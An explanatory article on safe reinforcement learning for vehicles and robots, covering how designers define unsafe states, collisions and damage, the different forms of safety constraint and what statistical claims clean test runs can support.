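# Unsafe states, collisions and damage in reinforcement learning for vehicles and robots

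## How a car or robot learns by trial and error, and where danger enters

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by letting it act, scoring the results, and adjusting the program so that actions with better scores become more likely. Engineers use it for driverless taxis, driver-assistance software and walking robots. In supervised learning, a program copies examples from experts, whereas in reinforcement learning it practises and needs only the score. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, say the method suits tasks where the goal is obvious but the way to reach it is not. They give the example of chess, where the aim is to take the king.

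The goal is harder to write down for a car on a road. The car should arrive without hurting anyone, but an engineer has to define "hurt" as something a program can compute, such as two outlines that overlap, a distance below some threshold, or a jolt above some number. Training then teaches the car to avoid only what the engineer defined. Every claim that such a machine is safe therefore depends on how someone defined an unsafe state, a collision or a damaged part, and these definitions differ a good deal. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez write that if the objective given to the agent departs from the true one, the agent cannot be safe however good the algorithm is.

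### One car and one robot

A car that has to turn right at a busy junction is an agent, and so is a four-legged robot that has to walk down a flight of stairs. Everything an agent interacts with is its environment. Time is divided into steps, say ten a second for the car and fifty for the robot.

The state is everything that affects what happens next. For the car, that includes its speed, the grip of the road and a child hidden behind a parked van. For the robot, it includes the angle of every joint, the tilt of the body and the height of the next stair. The observation is the part of the state that the sensors pick up, so it doesn't include the hidden child. An action is what the agent does in one step. The car sets a steering angle and an amount of braking, and the robot sets a target position for each motor. The policy is the rule, here a trained network, that turns observations into actions.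 After each step the agent receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible. An episode is one run of the task, such as a drive from kerb to kerb or a descent from the top stair to the bottom.

Most of the practice takes place in a simulator, a program that stands in for the environment by computing the next state and the reward from the current state and the agent's action. The robot can fall ten thousand times in simulation without any damage to hardware.

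Mathematicians call the whole arrangement a Markov decision process. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez write it as six items, $(S, A, r, P, \mu, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action, and $r$ gives the reward for each such step. $\mu$ says how likely each starting state is. The last item, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. The standard aim is a policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected discounted total:

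$$J_r^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\,\big]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the first step, $r_2$ the reward for the second, and so on. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the ways an episode can go under the policy, each weighted by its probability.

Neither $S$ nor $P$ marks a crash as bad. A state in which the bumper touches a cyclist is one element of $S$ among millions, and the physics in $P$ makes it no harder to reach than any other. The discount also reduces the weight of future crashes. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, a crash five seconds ahead has about 60% of the weight of an immediate one, and a crash twenty seconds ahead has about 13%.

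### Four places to write a danger down

The simplest way to account for danger is in the reward, by subtracting points when something bad happens. The agent will then trade danger off against its other rewards. Suppose a car earns one point for each second it saves and loses 100 points for a collision. If a manoeuvre saves a second but has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a collision, it gains one point and loses half a point on average, so training will favour it. If the chance is 1 in 50, the average loss is two points, and training will discourage it. The designer has made one collision equal to 100 saved seconds, perhaps without meaning to.

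A cost with a limit keeps the two apart. The designer adds a second number, $c$, which records only the unsafe events, and asks for the highest reward among the policies that satisfy

$$J_c^{\pi} \le \epsilon$$

where $J_c^{\pi}$ is some statistic of the cost, often its expected total, and $\epsilon$ is the amount the designer will tolerate. This is a constrained Markov decision process. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez illustrate it with an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. No gain in speed makes up for running flat. Many algorithms enforce the limit by charging the agent a price for each unit of cost, raising the price while the agent is over the limit and lowering it once the agent is under. With a penalty, then, the designer fixes the price and finds out afterwards how many collisions it buys. With a limit the designer fixes the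 amount, and training finds the price.

Termination affects learning less visibly. The designer ends the episode when the car hits something or the robot's body touches the ground. If the robot receives one point for every step it stays on its feet, with $\gamma = 0.99$, its discounted total can never exceed 100 points, and a fall forfeits whatever remains, so falling is discouraged even without an explicit penalty. If the robot instead loses one point for every step until it reaches the bottom stair, ten seconds of careful walking loses about 99 discounted points, while an immediate fall ends the episode after losing only a few. Training will then favour falling down the stairs unless the designer adds something else. Termination also prevents an agent whose episodes always stop at first contact from practising what comes next, such as braking before a second impact or falling in a way that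 spares the gearbox.

The last place is outside the learning problem. A filter between the policy and the motors checks each action the policy outputs and replaces those it classifies as dangerous. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has such a filter in its cars. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every path from the driving model against physical constraints and traffic law, and acts as "a hard backstop" when a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer is itself AI-based, and Waymo names reinforcement learning among its techniques, so it is more than a short list of fixed rules.

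A filter can protect a policy that has learned nothing about the danger. If the filter runs during training, the agent experiences the replacement action and never the crash, so it may learn to rely on the filter unless the designer also penalizes each override. If the filter runs only after training, the policy will not have trained with its interventions.

A person can also act as the filter, as a driver does who must watch the road while Tesla's software steers. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez's survey covers methods in which a human changes the agent's action to keep it safe. Their definition of safe reinforcement learning includes some means of human intervention, though they doubt that this alone makes an agent safe.

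One machine can use all four, and their definitions may differ. A simulator may count contact between two boxes as a collision, while the filter in the finished car checks whether its predicted path comes too close to an obstacle.

### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

"Safe reinforcement learning" can refer to safety during training or safety after deployment. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez adopt an older definition, under which the agent respects its constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". A policy that crashed a million times in simulation but never on the road meets this definition, as does a method that keeps a real robot upright throughout training but leaves it a mediocre walker.

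Simulated crashes are an acceptable part of training because an agent can learn from a penalty only if it incurs one. Waymo deliberately includes potential collisions in its simulations. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the trial-and-error part of its training takes place in a simulated environment, where the driving model receives rewards or penalties for its actions. Waymo (2026) reports billions of virtual miles of this practice. By contrast, a robot that learns on its own hardware physically falls, and someone has to pick it up each time.

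Learning by trial and error in simulation requires a simulator that reacts to the agent's actions. In replayed traffic, the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the agent does, which Waymo compares to stepping into a video replay. NVIDIA, a chip maker that also publishes driving models for carmakers, tests its models both on recordings and in a reactive simulator. NVIDIA reports that on 1,434 difficult recorded samples, its newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, predicted paths with an average error of 0.911 metres, counting the best of six guesses, against 0.916 metres for a smaller predecessor. That test cannot detect a collision that the model's own lane change would have caused. In AlpaSim, a simulator that feeds each action back into the scene, the two models scored 1.50 ± 0.13 and 1.37 ± 0.10 respectively. These margins overlap, so the larger model's lead is uncertain even there.

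What the agent learns about danger then depends on how closely the simulator resembles the street. Waabi, a company that develops self-driving vehicles, gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, based on its own method of pairing simulated drives with real ones, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Waymo claims the highest realism to date, also on its own internal benchmarks. Raquel Urtasun, Waabi's founder, told Axios that companies should prove a simulator's realism before regulators rely on simulated driving tests. That seems right, and it applies equally to training, because the agent has not met any danger that the simulator does not reproduce, whichever of the four places the designer used.

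Who or what gets hurt also matters. When the robot slips on the stairs, it may land on someone's foot, crack a tile or strip a gear, and a single "fall" signal records all of these as the same event. Tesla's software updates have addressed different kinds of harm one at a time. In the release notes for version 14.3 of its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, Tesla reported adding rewards for "better proactive safety" around small animals. The same notes listed potholes, which mostly threaten the car's own wheels and tyres, among future improvements. With version 15, in November 2026, Tesla claimed better detection of potholes and avoidance of deep standing water.

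### How much of this is in products

Reinforcement learning has reached commercial vehicles, mostly as one stage of training among several. For example, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 first learned from 80,000 hours of video and vehicle motion with written reasoning attached, according to *Training Cars to Reason*, a summary of the research. Reinforcement learning then refined the policy learned from this recorded driving, with rewards that included how well the model's reasoning matched reference answers. NVIDIA also describes Alpamayo 2 Super, a later model in the same family, as "post-trained" with reinforcement learning.

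That model has 34 billion parameters, and NVIDIA intends it mainly as a teacher. A carmaker trains a smaller network to copy it and installs the smaller network in the car. The car benefits from what the teacher learned about danger only to the extent that the smaller network preserves it. The carmaker can also train further, using the recipes for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. Electrek reported that the Mercedes-Benz CLA would be the first production car with NVIDIA's full driving software, including Alpamayo's reasoning. A buyer cannot tell from this how much of the car's behaviour came from trial and error.

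Waymo relies more on reinforcement learning, or at least describes it more fully. In what Waymo calls its inner learning loop, the driving model practises in the simulator while a second model, the Critic, assesses it. The Critic checks for breaches of safety and traffic law, clumsy turns and uncomfortable braking. An outer loop starts from real trips. The Critic flags poor driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives to use as training data, which is closer to learning from examples than to trial and error. Waymo does not publish the reward function or reinforcement learning's share of the training in either of its two accounts.

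Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* describes the approach of Wayve, a British developer, as end-to-end deep learning, in which a network replaces the hand-engineered chain of modules. This description leaves open whether Wayve uses reinforcement learning, because a developer can train such a network by imitation, reinforcement or both. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan reports that Wayve and Uber intend to launch a robotaxi service in London in 2026 and to expand to more than ten markets.

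Tesla's statements suggest that its system learns mainly by imitation, with reinforcement learning added. In *Article 39*, its safety submission for European approval, Tesla describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans", and argues that this makes the system incompatible with rules-based regulation. In the version 14.3 notes, it reported an upgraded "Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage" of training and attributed better handling of traffic lights to hard examples from customers' cars. Tesla gives no figure for how much that stage contributes.

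Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the version 15 release notes, which contain no item on reinforcement learning. Release notes list changes rather than methods, so the omission is weak evidence about whether Tesla used it. According to the notes, Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, now shares a vision encoder with the cars. An encoder turns images into features for the rest of the network, so this doesn't show how Optimus learned to walk or handle objects. Tesla credits the same encoder with improving the "critical intervention rate" by a factor of 25. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) points out that the company has not said how it defines a critical intervention or what baseline it used.

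## Unsafe states, and how often an agent may enter them

Training needs a rule that sorts states into acceptable and unacceptable ones, the kind of definition Tesla has not given for its critical interventions. The designer must also decide how often the agent may enter the unacceptable states. Two designers who agree on which states are unacceptable can still disagree about whether a policy is safe, because they may accept different limits on how often the agent enters them.

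### The failure set

The failure set, written $F$, contains the states in which the harm to be avoided has already happened. For a car, $F$ might contain every state in which the car's outline overlaps a person or another vehicle. For a robot on a staircase, it might contain every state in which the body, rather than a foot, touches a stair. States in which a crash is unavoidable but has not yet happened are not in $F$.

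Designers often train against a larger set, the unsafe set $U$, which adds a margin around the harm. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk. They counted it as unsafe, even if it hadn't fallen, when its base dropped below 0.67 metres, when it leaned more than about 20 degrees sideways or 29 degrees forwards or backwards, or when its centre of pressure left the area spanned by its feet. In a separate crawling task, they counted the same robot as unsafe whenever its base or head rose above 0.2 metres, so standing up was a violation. They counted a small drone as unsafe within 0.1 metres of any obstacle or the edge of the flying area, but ended the episode only on contact. The drone's violation rate therefore includes close passes as well as crashes. Readers of a chart of "violations" have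 to check whether the word means harm, closeness to harm, or a posture the experimenters didn't want.

### Error states, fatal transitions and broken requirements

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, start from a set of error states, which are undesirable or dangerous to enter. They give the example of a chemical plant that may explode when its temperature or pressure passes some threshold. The reward is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to make the same number reflect an explosion that could kill people. Control ends when the agent enters an error state, and the risk of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the probability of this ever happening:

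$$\rho^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big(s_t \in F \text{ for some } t \mid s_0 = s\big)$$

They tried this on a six-by-six grid with eleven error squares along two edges. One goal lay next to the error squares and another in a safer corner, and each move went astray with probability 0.21. A policy trained for reward alone had an average value of 0.46, but its risk exceeded the chosen limit of 13% from two of the ordinary squares. The policy with the lowest risk kept all 25 ordinary squares under the limit and had a value of 0.442. The error squares were the same in both cases, so whether an ordinary square was too risky depended on the policy the agent followed from there.

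Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, look at transitions instead, meaning single steps from one state to the next. A transition is fatal if its reward falls below a threshold $\tau$. They tested the idea on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine, in which more fuel gives more power but can also cause a damaging hum in the combustion chamber. With fuel $f$ between 0 and 1 and humming $h$, the reward after each step is

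$$r = 4f^2 - \left(\frac{h - f/5}{5}\right)^2$$

and the threshold is $-1$. At half fuel, humming above about 7.2 is therefore fatal. At 95% fuel the boundary moves up to about 10.9, because the extra power raises the reward. If the humming is what damages the turbine, the boundary has moved for a reason that has nothing to do with damage. The designer has saved the trouble of writing a separate cost, but now a profitable step can be rougher on the machine than an unprofitable one before it counts as fatal.

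*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) similarly observes that Hans and colleagues' wording ties risk back to reward. It also notes a drawback of error states, which is that an agent has to enter them repeatedly before it can estimate its risk from experience. These states include car collisions and helicopter crashes.

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that monitors a trained agent to predict safety violations. Its definition of an unsafe state is the broadest. A state is unsafe if it violates at least one stated safety requirement, such as a requirement that the vehicle detect and avoid obstacles, and an episode is unsafe if it contains an unsafe state. This can cover running a red light at an empty junction, where nobody is hurt, but only if a stated requirement forbids it. The paper's own example for autonomous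 vehicles is a state in which a collision occurs.

### State, action, transition or trajectory

A car at rest with its bumper against a wall may have rolled there gently or hit the wall at 50 km/h. If the state records only the car's present position and speed, both histories end in the same state. The crash differs in its transition to rest, where the speed fell from 50 km/h to zero within a step. A designer who cares about the force of an impact must therefore attach the cost to the transition, or add something like peak force to the state.

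Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the cost $C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ on transitions and require it to stay under a limit at every step. In one of their examples, a robot holding a glass may release it only when the glass stands on a stable surface. Opening the gripper is harmless in that state but breaks the glass in another, so the danger here depends on both the action and the state.

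Hans and colleagues call an action fatal in a given state if it leads to a fatal transition with positive probability. This definition is very strict. Almost every action on a public road would be fatal, because there is nearly always a tiny chance that another driver will swerve into the car. The definition suits their simulated turbine, whose next state follows exactly from the present one, much better than it suits a road junction.

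Some harm builds up over a whole trajectory. A motor might tolerate ten seconds of high current but burn out after sixty, without any single moment being the wrong one. A designer can handle this by adding a counter to the state. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the general version. The agent starts with a safety budget $\eta_0 = \epsilon$, and each step's cost $c$ reduces it:

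$$\eta_{t+1} = \frac{\eta_t - c(s_t, a_t)}{\gamma_c}$$

Here $\gamma_c$ is the discount applied to costs. Without discounting, $\gamma_c = 1$ and $\eta_t$ is the budget left at step $t$. Keeping the total cost within $\epsilon$ then means that the cost at each step must not exceed the budget left. The policy needs $\eta_t$ as an input because a motor with five seconds left in its budget may otherwise look the same as one with fifty.

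### A parked car, a scrape and a hidden post

Suppose another driver backs into the trained car while it is parked. This is an unsafe state according to Zolfagharian and colleagues' collision example, but it's unclear whether it is one under their obstacle requirement, because a parked car had no chance to avoid anything. It is an error state under Geibel and Wysotzki's definition if the designer counted all contact as an error, in which case the only relevant decision was where to park. Under Hans and colleagues' test, the answer depends on whether the designer subtracts enough points for being hit.

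The answer affects training. If other drivers hit the parked car in 1% of episodes whatever it does, no policy can satisfy a 0.5% limit on collisions. If they hit it only when it parks on busy streets, training will discourage parking there, which the designer may or may not want. Excluding these collisions from the count requires a rule for assigning blame, which $F$ does not include.

Suppose the car touches a garage wall at walking pace, 1.4 metres a second, and scrapes along it for three seconds. At ten steps a second, that is 30 steps of contact, while a crash at 14 metres a second that ends the episode takes one step. If each step in $F$ has a cost of 1, the scrape counts as thirty times worse than the crash. The designer could instead assign each event a single cost proportional to the car's kinetic energy. If the crash has a cost of 1, the scrape then has a cost of 0.01, because a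 tenth of the speed means a hundredth of the energy. A threshold on fatal transitions might leave out scrapes altogether, so calling both events collisions does not determine how to weigh them.

A car may hit an obstacle that its sensors miss, such as a low post behind it. The post is part of the state, so hitting it puts the car in $F$ whatever the car observed. A simulator stores the post's position and can count the collision. On a real street, the collision counts only if an instrument or person detects it, so the operational definition (the rule used to detect events in practice) can miss a harm that the written definition includes.

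The agent can still learn about hazards it cannot see, but only on average. If one parked van in a thousand hides a child, the policy may receive the same image for all thousand. It can learn to slow down near all vans, provided that the designer included the children in the simulation. Memory can help the agent tell apart situations that look the same. Geibel and Wysotzki discuss a controller for a tank with random inflows. If the controller observes only the time, it cannot tell when the tank is close to overflowing, but if it also has a record that the outlet has stayed shut throughout, it can infer a higher risk. Similarly, a car with a record of a child walking behind one van can treat that van differently from the others.

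### States that nobody has labelled

An agent may be required to avoid the unsafe set $U$, so that $s_t \notin U$, or to stay in the set $K$ of states that someone has verified as safe, so that $s_t \in K$. These requirements are equivalent only when every state belongs to either $U$ or $K$.

Suppose engineers have marked 50 of 1,000 road situations as unsafe and verified 600 others as safe. An agent that only has to avoid the 50 may enter any of the remaining 350, which could include a road under fresh snow. Those 350 are off limits to an agent that has to stay within the 600. The term "safe set" doesn't make this difference clear, because some authors use it for everything outside $U$, including unverified situations. Mestres and colleagues use it this way for their humanoid, whose safe set is a list of permitted heights and angles.

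Staying in $K$ is more cautious but requires more knowledge. Zhao and colleagues describe methods that confine the policy to a subset known in advance to be safe, and note that these need a lot of prior knowledge about the environment. Other methods start with a safe policy and enlarge the known subset only once they have enough information. These need less prior knowledge, but they expand exploration more slowly.

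Hans and colleagues tried gradual expansion on their turbine. Whenever the agent reached an unknown state, a backup policy took over and led it back to a known, safe area. They wrote the backup policy by hand in one experiment and learned it from 324 transitions recorded from a teacher in another. Neither experiment produced a fatal transition. The learned backup policy was worse, so the agent treated some actions as unsafe too early and explored a smaller area. The better of two learning methods still reached the optimal average reward of 1.166 on the data from either experiment. Caution did very little harm here, but the turbine has only two state variables and three actions, and on a road an agent could leave far more useful states unexplored.

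Verification doesn't solve the problem of the hidden post either, because if the engineers computed $K$ from a map without the post, $K$ may include the spot where the post stands.

### From a set to a limit

Once the designer has chosen $U$, the limit on entering it can take several forms. Wachi and colleagues collect seven. The most popular is the limit on expected cumulative cost already familiar from the constrained Markov decision process, written out here for an episode whose last step is $H$:

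$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma_c^{t}\, c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le \epsilon$$

The cost $c$ lies between 0 and 1 at each step, so it can express degrees of harm. If the designer only wants to count steps in the unsafe set, an indicator $\mathbb{I}$, equal to 1 inside $U$ and 0 outside, replaces the cost. This gives a limit on expected visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma_c^{t}\, \mathbb{I}(s_t \in U)\right] \le \epsilon$$

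A joint chance constraint restricts the probability of ever entering $U$ during the episode:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t \le H\big) \le \epsilon$$

The remaining forms work step by step or leave nothing to averages. One requires $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(s_t,a_t)] \le \epsilon_t$ at each step, which is weaker than it looks. If the cost is 1 in $U$ and the limit is 5% at each of 500 steps, the agent can average 25 unsafe steps an episode. Almost-sure limits hold with probability 1, either for the episode's total cost,

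$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma_c^t\, c(s_t,a_t) \le \epsilon\right) = 1,$$

or for the cost at every single step,

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big(c(s_t,a_t) \le \epsilon\big) = 1 \quad \text{for all } t.$$

In the seventh form, the threshold in this last condition varies over time, as a speed limit does during a drive.

An inequality connects expected visits with the probability of ever entering. Let $N$ be the number of steps an episode spends in $U$, without discounting. If the agent never enters, $N$ is 0, and if it does enter, $N$ is at least 1. Averaging over episodes gives

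$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N].$$

Wachi and colleagues derive the same result from Boole's inequality, which bounds the probability of at least one of several events by the sum of their probabilities. A designer who keeps expected visits at or below 0.05 has therefore also kept the probability of entering at or below 5%. The reverse fails, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N] = \mathbb{P}_{\pi}(N \ge 1) \times \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[N \mid N \ge 1],$$

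where the last factor is the average length of stay in the episodes that enter $U$ at all. When stays are long, the two quantities can be far apart.

Take two policies. Policy A spends 100 steps in the unsafe set in one episode out of 100 and stays out of it in the other 99. Policy B spends exactly one step there in every episode. Policy A's expected cost is $0.01 \times 100 = 1$, and policy B's is $1 \times 1 = 1$. The following undiscounted limits give every possible combination of verdicts:

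| Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 unsafe step per episode on average | Passes (1) | Passes (1) |
| At most a 5% chance of ever entering | Passes (1%) | Fails (100%) |
| Never more than 10 unsafe steps in any episode | Fails (sometimes 100) | Passes (always 1) |
| No unsafe step in any episode | Fails | Fails |

Which policy is worse depends on what $U$ contains. If $U$ means touching a pedestrian, policy B hits somebody on every trip, and the 5% limit rightly rules it out. If $U$ means driving within half a metre of a kerb, policy B's tenth of a second per trip is trivial, while policy A's ten seconds may indicate a loss of control. The designer therefore has to choose $U$ and the limit together.

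Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object to expected cost because it treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones alike. They propose a measure based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, because they take consecutive steps to indicate greater severity. This distinguishes one long stay in unsafe states from many brief ones within an episode. But averaging across episodes hides rare disasters, whatever is measured within each episode. If the longest run is averaged over all episodes, policies A and B tie again at 1, because policy A's run of 100 occurs in only one episode out of 100.

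Almost-sure limits must hold with probability 1, not just on average. Wachi and colleagues note that these limits usually bring more safety but less reward. They may be impossible to meet on a public road. If another driver can always hit the car, no policy avoids collisions with probability 1, and the designer must either assume that other drivers behave within certain bounds or accept a small probability of collision.

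### How discounting and termination shrink a crash

With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 500 has a weight of $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007. A policy that crashes at that step in every episode therefore has an expected discounted cost of about 0.007, which satisfies a limit of 5%, or even 1%. Step 500 is fifty seconds away for a car with ten steps a second, but ten seconds away for a robot with fifty, so the same discount factor makes the weight of future crashes fall faster per second for the robot.

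Geibel and Wysotzki show that the discounted risk never exceeds the true risk. They still use the discounted risk in some of their training because it guarantees that learning converges in simple cases, but they suggest using a second, undiscounted estimate to decide whether the policy has reached its risk limit. Anyone who trains with a discounted cost can likewise report the fraction of episodes that entered the unsafe set.

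Ending the episode at a crash also changes the expected cost. Geibel and Wysotzki give an episode a total cost of 1 if it reaches an error state and 0 if it doesn't. The expected undiscounted cost then equals the probability of ever entering an error state, so the visit limit and the chance limit are the same. If policy A's episodes end at the first unsafe step, its expected cost falls from 1 to 0.01, although its behaviour up to that step is unchanged. Policy B's expected cost stays at 1.

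The cap is reasonable when further harm makes no difference. Geibel and Wysotzki's tank problem requires the level to stay within bounds throughout, so once it has gone out of bounds, a second violation doesn't matter. The cap is less reasonable for a car that clips a van and then runs onto a pavement. The simulation stops when the car hits the van, so the cost is 1 however serious the rest of the crash would have been. Average costs from two experiments are therefore comparable only if both ended their episodes by the same rule.

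### Budgets in Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite of simulated environments for measuring how well agents respect safety constraints while they train. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, says that robots that interact with people "should never cause injury to the humans while exploring". Taken literally, this is an almost-sure limit on every step, both during and after training.

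The algorithms use a less strict constraint. Wachi and colleagues list the two methods they credit to Ray and colleagues under expected cumulative cost, where the designer sets a budget and the agent must stay within it on average. Later software packages, such as OmniSafe and SafePO, mostly implement either this form or the almost-sure limit on an episode's total. A positive budget of either kind permits some unsafe steps. Satisfying the constraint in such a benchmark therefore doesn't show that an agent never does harm, though it may be a sensible way to compare algorithms.

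To compare cost limits across benchmarks, readers also need the episode length, the cost of each event, the discount and the termination rule. If each step in the unsafe set has a cost of 1, an average limit of 10 per episode allows the agent to spend 2% of a 500-step episode there, or 1% of a 1,000-step episode. If the cost applies once per collision instead of once per step, the same limit allows an average of ten collisions per episode.

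### A probability limit on a humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues wanted to limit the probability of ever entering the unsafe set, which is not equivalent to an average cost. When they trained on that probability directly, learning tended to stall. They suggest that sparse feedback may be the reason. Each episode records only whether the robot entered the unsafe set, so a robot that leans too far at step 3 gets the same signal as one that does so at step 490.

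They therefore trained with a substitute constraint. In its simplest form, every unsafe step adds $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ to a total and every safe step subtracts $\delta/(T+1)$, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of a violation and $T+1$ is the number of steps in an episode. The expected total must not exceed zero. The humanoid's episodes lasted ten seconds at fifty steps a second, and $\delta$ was 0.1, so each safe step subtracted 0.0002. Without discounting, this limit allows an average of one unsafe step in ten episodes, so by the inequality above, at most 10% of episodes contain a violation. In practice they used a smoother version that subtracts slightly more for staying far from the boundary.

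They also used a discount factor of 0.99, because it worked better, and this weakens the guarantee. By their own formula, the probability of a violation is then at most $\delta\kappa$, where

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{k=0}^{T}\gamma^{-k}.$$

For 500 steps, $\kappa$ is about 30, so the bound is about 3. A probability can't exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. For the drone, with 1,000 steps and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 115. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed, and that the experiments do not meet all the theory's assumptions. A smaller credit for safe steps would restore the 10% guarantee but make the constraint more conservative.

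The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments. Over five training runs per task, Mestres and colleagues measured the fraction of episodes with at least one violation, which is the right measure for a limit on probability. The humanoid walked with substantially fewer violations than under PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and eventually earned comparable rewards. In a squatting task, their method was also safer than two established algorithms that limit expected cost. PPO with an extra penalty for unsafe states did about as well, but only when the penalty was well chosen, and the right size varied a lot between tasks. For the drone, raising the penalties made PPO's training unstable.

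Mestres and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real humanoid and a real drone. The drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena, but they do not state how many flights they made. A policy with a fairly high failure rate could still succeed on a few flights.

### What zero violations can rule out

Suppose a trained policy completes 1,000 independent episodes without a violation. If its true probability of a violation per episode is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

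$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

So the record rules out rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean episodes. At a rate of 0.3%, a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day would have about three violations a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester needs about three million clean episodes.

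Short tests can easily miss rare failures. Policy A enters the unsafe set in 1% of its episodes, so it has a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without a violation, while policy B would fail in the first. Looser claims need less evidence. For example, 29 episodes without a violation are enough to support the claim that the probability of a violation is at most 10%, the limit for the humanoid.

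The calculation requires independent episodes from a fixed policy. If a tester runs a policy 100 times on each of ten routes, and every repeat on a route plays out identically, there are only ten independent observations, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 0.3%. The bound is also unreliable if a team tests several policies and picks the one with the fewest violations. If twenty policies each have a true rate of 0.3%, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of them completes 1,000 episodes without a violation. The team can avoid this problem by testing the chosen policy again on new episodes.

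The instruments also have to detect violations reliably. If they detect only half of all violations, zero detected violations in 1,000 episodes gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on the real rate. Clean episodes give no bound for hazards that never appear in the test, such as low posts in a simulator that has none.

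## States from which failure can no longer be avoided

A car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from a kerb will hit it however hard it brakes, but the car is outside the failure set $F$ until it does. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to divide a system's states into safe, unsafe and irrecoverable. Irrecoverable states are not yet unsafe, but every available action leads to an unsafe state. At ten steps a second, the car covers 2.2 metres per step, so it hits the kerb within one step. A penalty that applies only in $F$ therefore arrives several seconds after the decisions that caused the collision.

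### Inevitable collisions, the tube and the safe set

Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, define an inevitable collision state as one from which the robot eventually hits an obstacle whatever trajectory it follows. The definition accounts for how both the robot and the obstacles move, so it depends on speed as well as position. *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a large wall. At low speed, the region where a collision is inevitable is hardly larger than the wall itself, but it grows dramatically as the vehicle goes faster.

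Control engineers reach much the same region by working backwards from the failure set. They separate what the agent does, the control $u$, from everything else that affects the outcome, the disturbance $d$, which may include gusts, patches of ice and other drivers. The backward reachable tube for a horizon of $T$ seconds, in the form that *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020) gives it, is

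$$\mathcal{B}(T) = \{x_0 : \exists\, d(\cdot)\ \ \forall\, u(\cdot)\ \ \exists\, t \in [0,T] \text{ with } x(t) \in F\}.$$

A starting state $x_0$ is in the tube if there is some disturbance such that, for every control, the system enters $F$ within the horizon. States already in $F$ qualify at time zero. The safe set is everything outside the tube.

When collision is the only harm, the horizon is infinite and the obstacles' movements are known, the tube consists of the failure set plus the inevitable collision states. *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis* (Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues, 2014) uses this connection to compute these states, with an algorithm for static surroundings.

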